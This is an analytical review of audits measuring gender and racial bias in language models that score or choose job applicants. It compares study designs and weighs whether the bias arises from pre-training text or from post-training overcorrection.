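Some audits found higher scores for women even when the models scored each CV separately. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes a *PNAS Nexus* study in which An and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs from 0 to 100. The researchers randomised work experience, education and skills along with the names, so they could compare the size of the name's effect with that of real qualifications.

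Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, but Black men scored lower than comparable White men. An and colleagues estimate that, at a given cutoff, such gaps change a candidate's chance of selection by roughly one to three percentage points, which is much smaller than the gap in Rozado's forced choices. "Pro-female" is an incomplete description of the results, since some of the women's lead over men comes from Black men's lower scores.

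Gaebler and colleagues also had models score one application at a time, and found a moderate advantage for women in eight models. The advantage changed little when the researchers varied which application materials they included or how they worded the task. However, all the applications were for teaching jobs, and most teachers are women. Human recruiters also tend to favour women for jobs held mostly by women, so this audit cannot distinguish a general preference for women from a stereotype about teachers.

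### Audits in which men did better

The best-known result in the opposite direction comes from an older kind of system, embedding models that rank CVs by similarity. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three of these models on nine occupations, for a total of 27 tests. Men's names did significantly better in 51.9% of the tests and women's names in 11.1%, with no significant difference in the rest.

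The 11% figure means that in three of the 27 tests the systems selected women's CVs significantly more often than men's. It does not mean that they selected women 11% of the time, and the gap within a single test could be quite small.

The direction of the gender bias also depended on race. According to the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024), the systems preferred Black women's names to Black men's in 67% of cases and Black men's in 15%. They never preferred Black men's names to White men's. Like An and colleagues, Wilson and Caliskan found that Black men were treated worst, although the two studies' overall gender results were opposite.

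Wilson and Caliskan found that the length of a CV and how common a name is in text both affected selection by similarity ranking. The numbers that represent a name are less reliable if the name was rare in the model's training data, and on a short CV the name makes up more of the document. Some of the apparent gender effect may therefore come from the particular names used. Their study is good evidence about a kind of search tool that some employers use, but it provides little evidence about how a chat model evaluates a candidate.

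Chat models have also favoured men. eWeek's *AI Hiring Tools 'Systematically Recommend Women for Lower-Wage Roles'* (2025) reports on *Who Gets the Callback?*, a study by Rochana Chaturvedi (University of Illinois, Chicago) and Sugat Chaturvedi (Ahmedabad University). They took 332,044 real job adverts from India and asked mid-sized open models, which anyone can download, whether an equally qualified man or woman should get the interview. They ran more than 40 million simulations, including variations on the prompt. Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. Women did worse in male-dominated occupations and better in female-dominated ones.

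The models in this study differed widely. Ministral, from the French company Mistral, recommended the woman for 1.4% of the adverts, while Google's Gemma recommended her for 87.3%. Most of the models favoured men, but that result depends on which models Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi included. If they had tested three models like Gemma and one like Ministral, most would have favoured women.

The task helps to explain these extreme figures. The models were given no CVs, only a job advert and the information that one candidate was a man and the other a woman. Without relevant information about the candidates, a slight lean towards one gender can decide nearly every case the same way. No sensible employer would screen candidates like this, and the rates of 1.4% and 87.3% probably overstate how strongly these models associate jobs with men or women.

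### Gaps that change direction with the occupation

Applicants now use language models to write their CVs and employers use them to read the results, so researchers from Bocconi University in Milan had models do both in *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 16 November 2026. Elass had registered the plan two years earlier, with gender differences in the CVs and in screening rates as the two main outcomes (*Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, 2024). Pay was not in the public registration, but it was part of the study by the time Elass, Gauthier and colleagues presented a working version that December (*Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, 2024).

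In *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) lists the six models in the final study: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. The models wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations in the US labour market, an average of 60 per model for each occupation. The researchers varied only the applicant's gender in the request.

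At this stage, the CVs for women already stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion, more often than those for men. After the researchers had removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a separate program could still use the wording to classify CVs as being for a man or a woman with 81% accuracy. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) explains that this figure applies to the generated CVs, not to those of real applicants.

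A woman could thus lose points because of how the model wrote her CV or because of how it reacted to her gender when reading it. One can write this as a sum. Let *S*(*w*, *l*) be the average score of CVs written for gender *w* and labelled with gender *l*, where *f* is female and *m* is male. Then

*S*(*f*, *f*) − *S*(*m*, *m*) = [*S*(*f*, *f*) − *S*(*f*, *m*)] + [*S*(*f*, *m*) − *S*(*m*, *m*)].

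The first bracket compares the same CV under two labels, as an ordinary correspondence experiment does. The second compares two differently worded CVs under the same label. Both effects contributed to the gap in the Bocconi study. Audits like Rozado's, in which models wrote the CVs with no gender specified, can detect only the first effect.

Across all 98 occupations, the average difference between women's and men's scores was close to zero. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where at most 10% of workers are women, and higher by about the same amount where more than 80% are. In a simulated shortlist for the occupations with under 10% women, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to be selected.

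This 4.8-point gap matters more when the shortlist is more selective. If half of the men get through, 45.2% of women do, and the adverse impact ratio is 0.90, comfortably above the four-fifths threshold. If only 20% of men get through, 15.2% of women do, and the ratio is 0.76, which would count as a warning sign. The line that Galos and Coppock fitted to data on human recruiters predicts a disadvantage of about 2.6 points for women in an occupation that is 5% female. The models' gap is in the same direction and of a similar order of magnitude.

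The recommended salaries followed a different pattern. When the input revealed the applicant's gender, the models recommended salaries 1.6% lower for women on average, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations where men's and women's actual pay differs most, the shortfall reached about $186. These gaps did not cancel out across occupations, probably because the real pay gaps don't either. Women are a majority in some occupations and a minority in others, but they earn less than men in most of them. A model that had learned these labour-market patterns would produce this combination of results.

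Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School reads the study the same way in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions. He describes AI as a mirror of the labour market, penalising women where women are a minority and men where men are. He also points out that the pay gap in the models' advice is far smaller than the real one. The mirror comparison describes the slope reasonably well, but it doesn't show at which stage of training a model picked up the pattern.

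According to Antipov, instructing the models to be gender-neutral left the gap almost unchanged. An instruction to favour women raised women's scores far too much in every kind of occupation, by more than 20% according to Carrasco Farré. The models could clearly act on an instruction about gender, so the neutral one did not fail because they hadn't processed it. Perhaps they could not detect the bias in their ordinary judgements.

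Giving the models more detail about the candidate's education and experience made the CVs for men and women more alike, but the bias in evaluation remained. Statistical discrimination should fade as a CV becomes more complete, so the remaining bias suggests that at least part of it comes from a direct association between gender and suitability for the job.

A study from Mexico also found that gender bias depended on occupation. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) had a language model score more than 14,000 synthetic CVs in six occupations, then changed only the name and stated gender. Women's CVs for truck driving jobs scored higher when presented as men's, while men's CVs for nursing and primary teaching jobs scored higher when presented as women's. Because these CVs were designed for a country other than the US, the pattern is less likely to depend on details of the US labour market.

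The one exception was that the model favoured women for chief financial officer, a senior, well-paid job that people tend to associate with men. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found nearly the reverse, with men doing especially well in better-paid roles.

### How far the results can be reconciled

Side by side, the studies agree more than their headlines suggest.

| Study | Task | Overall gap | Do women do better where more women work? |
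|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado | Choice between two CVs | Pro-female, 13.8 points | Yes |
| Rozado | Rating of single CVs | Close to zero | Not given |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Choice without CVs | Pro-male in most models | Yes |
| *Automating inequality?* | Scoring of single CVs | Close to zero | Yes |
| Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa | Scoring of single CVs | Varies by occupation | Mostly |

The choice of occupations explains some of the conflict. *Automating inequality?* found a gap of 2.7% in men's favour where about 5% of workers are women, and 2.7% in women's favour where about 90% are. As a rough illustration, a straight line through these two results crosses zero at roughly 47% women. On that line, an audit of jobs that average 25% women would find a gap of about 1.4% in men's favour, and an audit of the same model using jobs that average 75% women would find about 1.7% in women's favour.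 An audit restricted to teachers would also find a gap in women's favour.

The mix of jobs explains only part of the contradiction between earlier studies, although Carrasco Farré thinks it explains why they disagreed. The models Rozado tested favoured women in all 70 professions, including those with very few women, so no selection from those 70 would have shown a preference for men. The mix of jobs also can't explain why Ministral and Gemma produced opposite results for the same adverts. Occupation accounts for differences in slope and some differences in average, but these models also differ in their overall level of gender preference.

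The format of the task accounts for more. Rozado's comparison of ratings and choices is the best evidence, because he used the same models and CVs for both, and the gap went from negligible in the ratings to 13.8 points in the choices. The results from *Automating inequality?* fit this well, since scoring single CVs also produced an average gap near zero. But Rozado's average rating gap covers all 70 professions, so a penalty for women in some could cancel out a bonus in others, as happened in the Bocconi average.

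Still, the forced-choice format cannot determine which gender a model favors. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also used forced choices, and most of the models they tested chose men. A forced choice seems to enlarge whatever preference a model has, but the preference must have another source.

Neither the age nor the size of a model consistently predicts which gender it favours. The embedding models of 2024 favoured men and the chat models of 2025 favoured women, but Gaebler and colleagues, who started with the now very old GPT-3.5, had already found a moderate advantage for women. The much newer models in *Automating inequality?* show almost no average gap. Rozado's 22 models all preferred women, including small open ones such as Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. A fair test of the effect of model generation would give successive versions from one developer the same task.

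In Rozado's experiments, the strength of the gender signal had a modest effect. Stating gender explicitly raised women's share of wins from 56.9% to 58.9% in the CV experiment, and removing the explicit statement from the desirable scenarios in Rozado's report on fairness lowered it from 56.4% to 54.1%. The models favored women with or without the statement. If a name is a weak signal, audits that use only names will find smaller gaps than those that state the candidate's gender, even if the models are equally biased.

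In *Automating inequality?*, the way gender was signaled changed the direction of one model's bias. Antipov reports that when the researchers indicated gender through names alone, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations with a large pay gap, but GPT 5.4 recommended higher pay for them. A weaker signal should shrink a gap rather than reverse it. A plain statement of gender may look more like a test of fairness than a name does and so trigger different trained behavior, or the names may have carried information about age or class. Neither explanation has direct support so far.

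The hardest contrast to explain is between two models of about the same size. Mistral 7B chose women more often than men when it was given two full CVs in Rozado's study. Ministral, a similar model from the same company, almost always chose the man when it was given only a job advert. Their different training might explain this. The CVs might also matter, if a model falls back on stereotypes about the job when it has no other information but applies a learned preference for women when it has candidates to evaluate. Running both models on both tasks would settle the question and cost very little.

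## The case that the bias comes from the pre-training text

A language model cannot predict text well without learning which genders are associated with which jobs. On the pre-training view, the model uses those associations when it judges a CV, so a gender gap in screening ultimately comes from what people have written. Models almost certainly learn the associations, but it is much less certain that the associations determine how a model judges a candidate.

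### Why predicting text teaches gender associations

At every token, pre-training penalises the model by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in the corpus "the nurse said that" leads to "she" 90% of the time and to "he" 10% of the time. If the model gives "she" a probability of *q* and "he" the rest, its average penalty is

−0.9 ln(*q*) − 0.1 ln(1 − *q*).

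The penalty is lowest at *q* = 0.9, where it is about 0.33. A model that gave both pronouns an equal chance would have a penalty of 0.69, about twice as high. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the text, including any stereotypes.

A screening prompt gives the model a job title, a CV and a name, and the model answers using the same weights it uses to predict pronouns. Those weights also reflect how people write about men and women at work in news stories, staff profiles and letters of recommendation. Post-training adjusts the weights using far less data. A defender of the pre-training view would say that post-training can change how a model talks but is unlikely to be where it learned who does which job.

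The audits' best evidence for this view is that women do better in occupations where more women work. Most of the audits find this pattern, including *Automating inequality?*. A developer would have little apparent reason to train a model to mark down women who apply to drive trucks and men who apply to be nurses, but a model could easily learn to do both from text written by people in a segregated labour market.

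### Word associations and the labour market

Evidence that text carries these associations is older than chat models. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2016, published in *Science* in 2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan studied word embeddings made with GloVe, a method that gives each word a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. The version they used was trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. GloVe has no post-training, so any bias in it must come from the text or from the way the method learns.

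For each occupation word *w*, they measured its cosine similarity to eight female words, such as "woman" and "daughter", and to eight male words. They then calculated

*s*(*w*) = (mean similarity to female words − mean similarity to male words) / (standard deviation of all 16 similarities).

Across 50 occupations, this score had a correlation of 0.90 with women's share of the workers in 2015 US labour statistics, although the program had processed only which words occur near each other. Squaring the correlation shows that a straight line accounts for about 81% of the variation. For first names that both men and women use, such as Kelly and Jesse, the same method gave a correlation of 0.84 with the census figures.

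Caliskan and colleagues concluded that a system which learns enough about language to use it will also acquire the culture's associations, including the harmful ones. They proposed a new default assumption for research on human prejudice. Before looking for a more elaborate cause of an unfair decision, researchers should check whether it merely reproduces regularities the person absorbed with the language. Applied to screening, this default would put the burden of proof on anyone who blames a later stage of training, though Caliskan and colleagues did not necessarily expect it to be true in most cases.

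A correlation of 0.90 is probably at the high end. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.57 in a similar test with 62 occupations and UK statistics. That accounts for about a third of the variation.

Embeddings reflect beliefs about jobs as well as who does them. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) tried to predict each occupation's gender association from both women's share of its workers and crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female the job is. When both were included, only the ratings had a statistically significant link to the association. Kotek and colleagues later found something similar in chat models, at least for the pronoun "he". One would expect this if models learn from human writing, which contains writers' stereotypes as well as facts.

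Some of these associations are crude. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), for example, the embeddings matched John with "computer programmer" and Mary with "homemaker". The researchers warned that software built on such associations could make it harder for women to be recognised as computer scientists, which is essentially the worry about CV screening.

Even in this simple case, the result depended partly on how the text was processed. Caliskan and colleagues note that methods like GloVe compress the raw counts of which words occur together, and that this substantially strengthens the signal. Earlier pilot experiments with the raw counts gave much weaker results.

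### From Dolma to the outputs of OLMo 7B

Word embeddings cannot write a profile or assess a candidate. Thaler and colleagues looked for the same link in OLMo 7B, a model that generates text. This predecessor of Olmo 3 was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens of the Dolma corpus. For each of 220 occupations, the researchers sampled up to 100,000 Dolma documents and looked for gendered words in the sentences that mentioned the job. They discarded any text with no gendered words or with words of both genders.

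Only 28 of the 220 occupations in Dolma leaned female. The most female was "homemaker", at 84.8%. Women were also a smaller share of the mentions than of the real workforce. Dolma therefore reflects the gender segregation of the labour market and also overrepresents men overall.

The researchers then had three versions of the model write about people in each occupation: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and an "Instruct" version with both SFT and preference training (DPO). They used 23 prompts per occupation and four settings that control word choice, and collected 50 responses for each combination. That is about 3 million texts across the three models, although the paper gives a total of over 16 million.

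Women's share of each job in the base model's outputs correlated strongly with their share in the Dolma corpus. The correlation was only moderate for the two later versions, and their overall gender balance had changed a great deal. The table gives women's share of the outputs minus their share in Dolma, in percentage points.

| Sector | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
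| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Healthcare practitioners | −12.6 | +19.1 | +37.0 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Average | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

Thaler and colleagues write that the base model amplifies bias and that it "deamplifies" women. Both phrases describe the same result, the −8.5 in the table. Women's share was lower in the base model's output than in Dolma, so an imbalance that already favoured men grew. The researchers write that the Instruct model "amplifies" women by 27.1 points, and they count this as a partial remedy for women's under-representation.

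Instruction tuning is only a partial remedy because the stereotypes about particular jobs largely remain. The Instruct model made women the majority in most occupations but raised their share least in repair and construction. Its average distance from parity was 0.25, the same as Dolma's, because it had replaced many male majorities with female ones. The base model was furthest from parity, at 0.35.

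The results for engineering and construction are hard to explain by pre-training alone. The published scores imply that women are about 19% of the mentions in architecture and engineering in Dolma and about 13% in construction. In the Instruct model's texts, women are about 70% of the people in architecture and engineering but only around a quarter of those in construction. The mention counts give no obvious reason for women's share to rise so much more in one sector than in the other. Post-training seems to have affected the two sectors differently, or to have drawn on a difference between them that the counts miss.

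Part of the shift may come from the prompts. The base model received openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", while the later versions received requests, such as to profile a person who does the job. A request for a profile may lead a model to invent a named individual, whereas a sentence about "the mechanic" may continue with "he". In the study, prompt type and word-picking settings together explained less than 3% of the variation within each model. This suggests that the choice of prompt within each set mattered little, but it doesn't show how much the switch from one set to the other mattered.

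The difference between the SFT and Instruct versions is safer evidence because both received the same prompts. Women's share rose by a further 16.6 points between them. Different prompts could therefore explain at most the first 19 points of the total rise of about 36 from the base model to the Instruct model.

Thaler and colleagues conclude that developers need to deal with bias in the pre-training data. Their results support this for the slope, since the ranking of jobs by gender is visible in the corpus, strong in the base model and still recognisable at the end of training. The results support it much less for the level, which later training reversed.

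### A stereotype about age

Gender stereotypes about occupations are hard to interpret because the labour market is segregated by gender. A model that links nurses with women may have learned a fact, a prejudice or both. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) avoids this problem by studying age. In US census data, men and women in the workforce do not differ systematically in age, and occupations with more women do not have younger workers. A model that represents working women as younger than working men is therefore not reproducing a fact about the workforce.

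Online media consistently show women as younger than men. Guilbeault and colleagues found this pattern across nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, whether the ages came from people's estimates, software or birth dates. Female celebrities on the film site IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones when photographed. In production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year the researchers checked, yet Google's images showed the men as older.

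The researchers found the same association between men and older age in text. Using the internal representations of GPT-2 Large, they placed 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chief of staff", on one scale from female to male and another from young to old. The two scales had a correlation of 0.87, so the more male a category was, the older it tended to be. Eight other language models showed similar patterns. GPT-2 Large matters most here because it was trained only to predict web text, without the post-training that turns a model into an assistant, so its link between men and older age arose during pre-training.

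The researchers then tested whether an assistant would apply the stereotype in hiring. In June 2024 they had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 CVs for 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names that were similar in popularity and in the age they suggested. The prompt asked for a date of birth, a graduation date and the total years of relevant experience. Applicants with female names were 1.6 years younger than those with male names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less experience. The age gap was similar when the model chose the applicant's gender itself.

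ChatGPT also rated the CVs from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and age helped men more than women, so older men scored highest. But among young applicants, women scored higher than men. The effects were small. Each extra year of age added only a few hundredths of a point, so an age difference of 1.6 years would change a score by around 0.1.

These ratings are weaker evidence about screening than the CVs are about stereotypes. The model rated CVs it had written itself, and they differed in content as well as in name, so the ratings do not isolate the effect of gender as a correspondence experiment would. Real American CVs also rarely give a date of birth. An employer who uses a model only to read CVs that applicants wrote themselves would avoid the invented gap in experience.

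GPT-4o mini's behaviour alone cannot show which stage of training produced the bias, because the model had been through both pre-training and post-training. Guilbeault and colleagues expected the bias because ChatGPT learned from internet data, but they leave the causal mechanism to future research. One possible cause they raise is that men write a disproportionate share of the text on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, which developers often use for training.

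Still, the age result supports the pre-training view. A developer might deliberately train a model to write about more female engineers, but is unlikely to train it to give women a year less experience. The simplest explanation is that the association was in the text and post-training did not remove it. Stanford University's (2025) summary of the research reports that the researchers criticize companies for relying too much on simplistic filtering. Filters aimed at sexist statements would not catch a graduation date that is 1.3 years too late.

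### Why models might favour women when the text mostly mentions men

None of this explains why so many audits find a preference for women. Dolma mentions men more often than women in 192 of 220 occupations, and the base model trained on it leans further toward men. Yet the 22 models in Rozado's CV experiment chose women more often in all 70 professions. Most of those models were not trained on Dolma, but other web text is probably similar. If the models' choices followed how often the text mentions each gender, they should have chosen men more often in almost every profession.

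A defender of the pre-training view can reply that how often people write about a group is different from how favourably they write about it. Suppose a corpus has 850 sentences about male engineers, 60% of them approving, and 150 about female engineers, 80% of them approving. A model trained to predict this text will therefore usually produce a man when asked to invent an engineer, but it will give a higher probability to a favourable assessment of an engineer named Susan than of one named David.

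A writer can treat men as the default without thinking well of them, and researchers measure default status and favorability separately. *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* distinguishes whether a stereotype is positive or negative from how representative it is. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* concerns only who counts as the default person. In embeddings trained on more than 630 billion words of web pages, general words for people, such as "individual", were closer to words for men than to words for women.

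Psychological research also gives a reason to expect warmer writing about women. In 1994 Alice Eagly and Antonio Mladinic coined the phrase "women are wonderful" for the finding that people attribute more positive traits to women than to men. In one of their earlier studies, 203 psychology students at Purdue University expressed a more favourable attitude to women in questionnaires. Laurie Rudman and Stephanie Goodwin later measured how quickly people paired pleasant and unpleasant words with each gender. Both men and women favoured women, and women preferred their own gender far more strongly than men preferred theirs. Research across 44 countries confirmed the effect in several, though it was weaker in more gender-equal countries. If people's writing reflects these attitudes, a model trained on it would learn them.

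The closest measurement in language models is in *Quantifying gender bias towards politicians in cross-lingual language models*. Most of the models generated negative words more often about male politicians than about female politicians, and the genders differed more in positive words than in negative ones. The reply needs a result in this direction, but the researchers attribute this one to several strongly positive words associated with women, such as "beloved" and "marry".

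A favourable view of women does not necessarily make them seem better qualified for a job. Eagly and Mladinic thought this view might come from associating women with nurturing, and psychologists disagree about whether it extends to women who depart from traditional roles. It might help a woman applying for a nursing job but do little for one applying for an engineering job. For the pre-training text to explain Rozado's results, it would have to describe women as better at the work, or the model would have to turn general warmth into a judgement of competence. The politician results do not show that either happens.

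Evidence from human recruiters also weakens the reply. If people think women are wonderful and this affects hiring, recruiters should favour women in all occupations. Galos and Coppock found only a small average advantage for women, and a penalty in the most male-dominated occupations. So either the attitude does not affect human hiring or it is too weak to outweigh stereotypes about jobs. It could still work differently in a model, which learns from all kinds of writing and not only from recruiters, but that needs separate evidence.

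Rozado's layoff scenarios also fit this explanation poorly, because the models barely favoured women in them. A generally positive portrayal of women in web text could hardly explain why Ministral and Gemma gave opposite recommendations for the same job adverts, since their developers presumably trained both on large amounts of similar text. Differences in the text each company selected might explain it, but the companies have not published their selections.

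Thaler and colleagues counted mentions, which cannot show how favourably a corpus describes men and women in the same occupation, particularly how competent it makes them sound. That comparison is still missing. If the preference comes from the tone of the pre-training text, the base model should already favour women when it evaluates candidates, before anyone has trained it to be an assistant.

### Why the correlation with the corpus does not settle the cause

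In one sense the pre-training text must be the cause of what a base model associates with each job. OLMo 7B's weights began as random numbers, and before post-training it learned only from Dolma. The correlation that Thaler and colleagues report concerns a narrower claim, that the model's output follows the gendered words near a job title. Those words often appear with other cues, such as first names, descriptions of physical work and references to pay or family. If the model relies mainly on these other cues, balancing the pronouns would leave much of the stereotype in place.

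For the later versions, a common cause could produce the same correlation. The labour market influences what people write on the web, the example answers they write, and the answers they prefer. A stereotype that appears in both Dolma and the finished assistant may have survived from pre-training, or the model may have learned it again in post-training. Thaler and colleagues did not analyse the instruction-tuning data in depth, so their results cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

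As with the labour statistics, a model can rank occupations in the same order as the corpus and still over-represent women in all of them. Even a perfect correlation would therefore not resolve the main disagreement between the audits, which is about the average gap.

Finally, the corpus counts do not explain why the base model's share of women was 8.5 points below Dolma's. The model may exaggerate majorities as it learns, or the comparison may be uneven. A prompt like "The [occupation] went to" reads like the start of a story. If the stories in Dolma have more male characters than its other documents, a model that matched the stories' gender ratio would appear to amplify the bias. To find out which features of the text matter, researchers have to change them, retrain the model and compare the results.

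## The case that post-training creates the bias

Web text mentions men more often than women in most jobs, yet most recent audits find that assistants lean towards women. Post-training takes place after a model learns from web text and before it is audited, so it is an obvious possible cause. According to the overcorrection hypothesis, developers train assistants not to discriminate against women and minorities, and this training goes too far, so the assistants end up preferring them.

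### How training against discrimination could overshoot

Gadhia and colleagues describe SFT and DPO as methods that developers have used to reduce biased treatment of demographic groups. Companies also have a commercial reason to worry more about bias against women than bias against men. Amazon's tool became notorious for marking down women, and a tool that marked down men would probably attract less criticism. If this concern affects how people or models judge answers during training, the training may go beyond equal treatment and lead models to favor women.

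Suppose a model's answers about equally qualified candidates vary by chance, some leaning towards the man and some towards the woman. Training can shift the average but cannot remove the variation. The judges deduct three marks for each point of lean towards the man and one mark for each point towards the woman. The total penalty is lowest when

3 × *P*(answer leans towards the man) = 1 × *P*(answer leans towards the woman),

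which means that 75% of the answers lean towards the woman. None of the judges wanted this, and they marked down every one of those answers. The preference comes entirely from the unequal penalties. The 3:1 ratio is invented, and the hypothesis depends on whether real judges have an imbalance of this kind.

Overcorrection in post-training could explain the overall size of the gender gap, but not why it differs between occupations. A general push in women's favour would improve their results in every occupation and leave jobs such as truck driving and nursing in the same order when ranked by gender gap. Someone who attributes the bias to overcorrection can therefore accept that pre-training taught the model which jobs are male and which are female.

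The hypothesis fits Rozado's layoff scenarios less well. A model that had learned to avoid disadvantaging women should presumably avoid choosing them for layoffs and evictions, but the models chose women for unpleasant outcomes almost as often as they chose men. Perhaps the training examples deal mostly with opportunities such as jobs and promotions, though this is a guess.

### How post-training could teach a preference by accident

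Post-training could also create a preference without anyone thinking about gender. Many of the example answers in SFT come from other companies' assistants. For the instruction-following version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues replaced older answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones by GPT-4.1. A model that learns to imitate these answers may also learn how GPT-4.1 writes about women, so one developer's overcorrection could spread to another developer's model.

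Preference training can have a less obvious effect, because it teaches the model from the difference between two answers. Take the simplest case, in which every answer has one character and the model can adjust only the probability that this character is a woman. The first step of DPO then changes the log-odds of a woman in proportion to

(share of women in the better answers) − (share of women in the worse answers).

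The better answers can therefore have a majority of men and still push the model towards women, if the worse answers have an even larger majority of men.

Thaler and colleagues found that the preference data for the first OLMo assistant had an average imbalance towards male words of 12.8% in the better answers and 20.4% in the worse ones. They suggest that this difference raised women's share of the model's output.

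During SFT, the same model may simply have moved to the gender balance of its new examples without overshooting it. In the SFT data, 39% of the gendered words that appeared with occupations were female, and the published scores imply that women were very roughly 35 to 40% of the people in the SFT model's texts. DPO then took the model well past the balance of the SFT data.

Olmo 3's preference data could have a similar effect. In some of its multi-turn conversations, the preferred answer comes from GPT-4o and the rejected one from GPT-3.5. If GPT-4o treats women more favourably than GPT-3.5 does, training rewards that difference along with all the others. But only 10,000 of the roughly 260,000 preference examples are multi-turn, and few of those are likely to involve job candidates, so the effect is probably small.

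### JobFair and "overdebiasing"

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *JobFair*, were among the first to report that chat models favoured women in hiring, and they called the problem "overdebiasing". The ten models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, are now old. They used 300 real CVs, 100 each from healthcare, finance and construction, where women make up 65%, 42% and 22% of the global workforce respectively. After removing names and other clues to gender, they made three versions of each CV, one with the line "Gender: Male", one with "Gender: Female" and one with neither. Each model scored every version from 0 to 10, and the researchers ranked the three versions by score, giving ties the average rank.

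All ten models ranked the female version higher on average. The gap was statistically significant in at least one industry for seven of them, and in all three industries for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In five models, men were at a significantly greater disadvantage in healthcare, which has the largest share of women, than in the other industries. Other audits also found that men's disadvantage increases with the share of women in a field.

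The neutral version shows whether a model is rewarding women or penalising men. Most often, either the male version ranked below the other two, which tied, or the female version ranked above the other two. An effort to protect women could easily lead a model to rank their CVs higher, but it is harder to see why it would lead the model to rank a CV marked "male" below one with no gender.

Ranks can make a small difference look large. If the scores are 8, 8 and 7, the lowest score gets rank 3 and the other two share rank 1.5, just as they would if the scores were 8, 8 and 2. In the first version of *JobFair*, the gaps in raw scores were not statistically significant. In the current version, the researchers use a different test for the scores and get results very similar to those for ranks. The direction of the bias therefore seems fairly secure, but we can't tell much from the ranks about how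 many points a man loses.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also tested whether the bias was statistical, in which case the gap should shrink as the CV gets longer, or taste-based. They cut each CV to about 10%, 40% and 60% of its content and fitted

rank gap = *α* + *β* × log(number of words),

where a positive gap means that the male version ranks lower and each CV has its own *α*. They treat a *β* of zero as a sign of taste-based bias. For eight of the ten models, *β* was not significantly different from zero.

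The exceptions were Claude 3 Sonnet (*β* = −0.066) and Llama 3 8B (*β* = 0.038). With natural logarithms and the reported average *α* of 0.553, Claude 3 Sonnet's predicted gap falls from 0.25 ranks for a 100-word CV to 0.10 for a 1,000-word one. The researchers interpret Llama 3 8B's negative *α*, −0.165, as a taste-based bias against women, but *α* is the predicted gap for a one-word CV. The same formula gives a gap of about zero at 100 words and 0.10 in women's favour at 1,000, so the model shows no bias against women on CVs of realistic length.

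The results for the other eight models are suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers ran about 100 tests and so used a very strict threshold for significance, which means they could easily have missed a modest effect of CV length. A constant gap also doesn't show which stage of training produced it, because a model could learn a direct association between gender and merit from either web text or preference data. "Overdebiasing" implies that attempts to remove bias went too far, but Wang, Wu and colleagues tested only finished assistants. Their results are consistent with overcorrection, but also with other causes.

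### From GPT-3.5 to newer models

If developers overcorrected, the gender gap should change direction between older and newer models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, published in June 2026 by three finance researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, looked for this change. For each of about 6,000 entry-level US job adverts, the researchers created four sets of matched candidates whose names signalled race and gender. Each of 13 models was shown one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview, which gave 48,048 male-female pairs per model. The table shows eight of these models, with gaps in percentage points and "none" where the gap was not statistically significant.

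| Model | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.92, pro-male | 2.12, pro-White |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.85, pro-female | 0.61, pro-Black |
| GPT-5.4-mini | None | None |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.80, pro-female | None |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.41, pro-female | 0.70, pro-Black |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84, pro-female | 3.01, pro-Black |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.12, pro-female | 1.04, pro-Black |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 0.37, pro-Black |

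GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was also the only one that favoured men. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, mostly by less than one point. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest gap, at 5.80 points. It approved only about 25% of candidates, so with that gap it selected men at roughly 0.79 times the rate of women, just below the four-fifths threshold.

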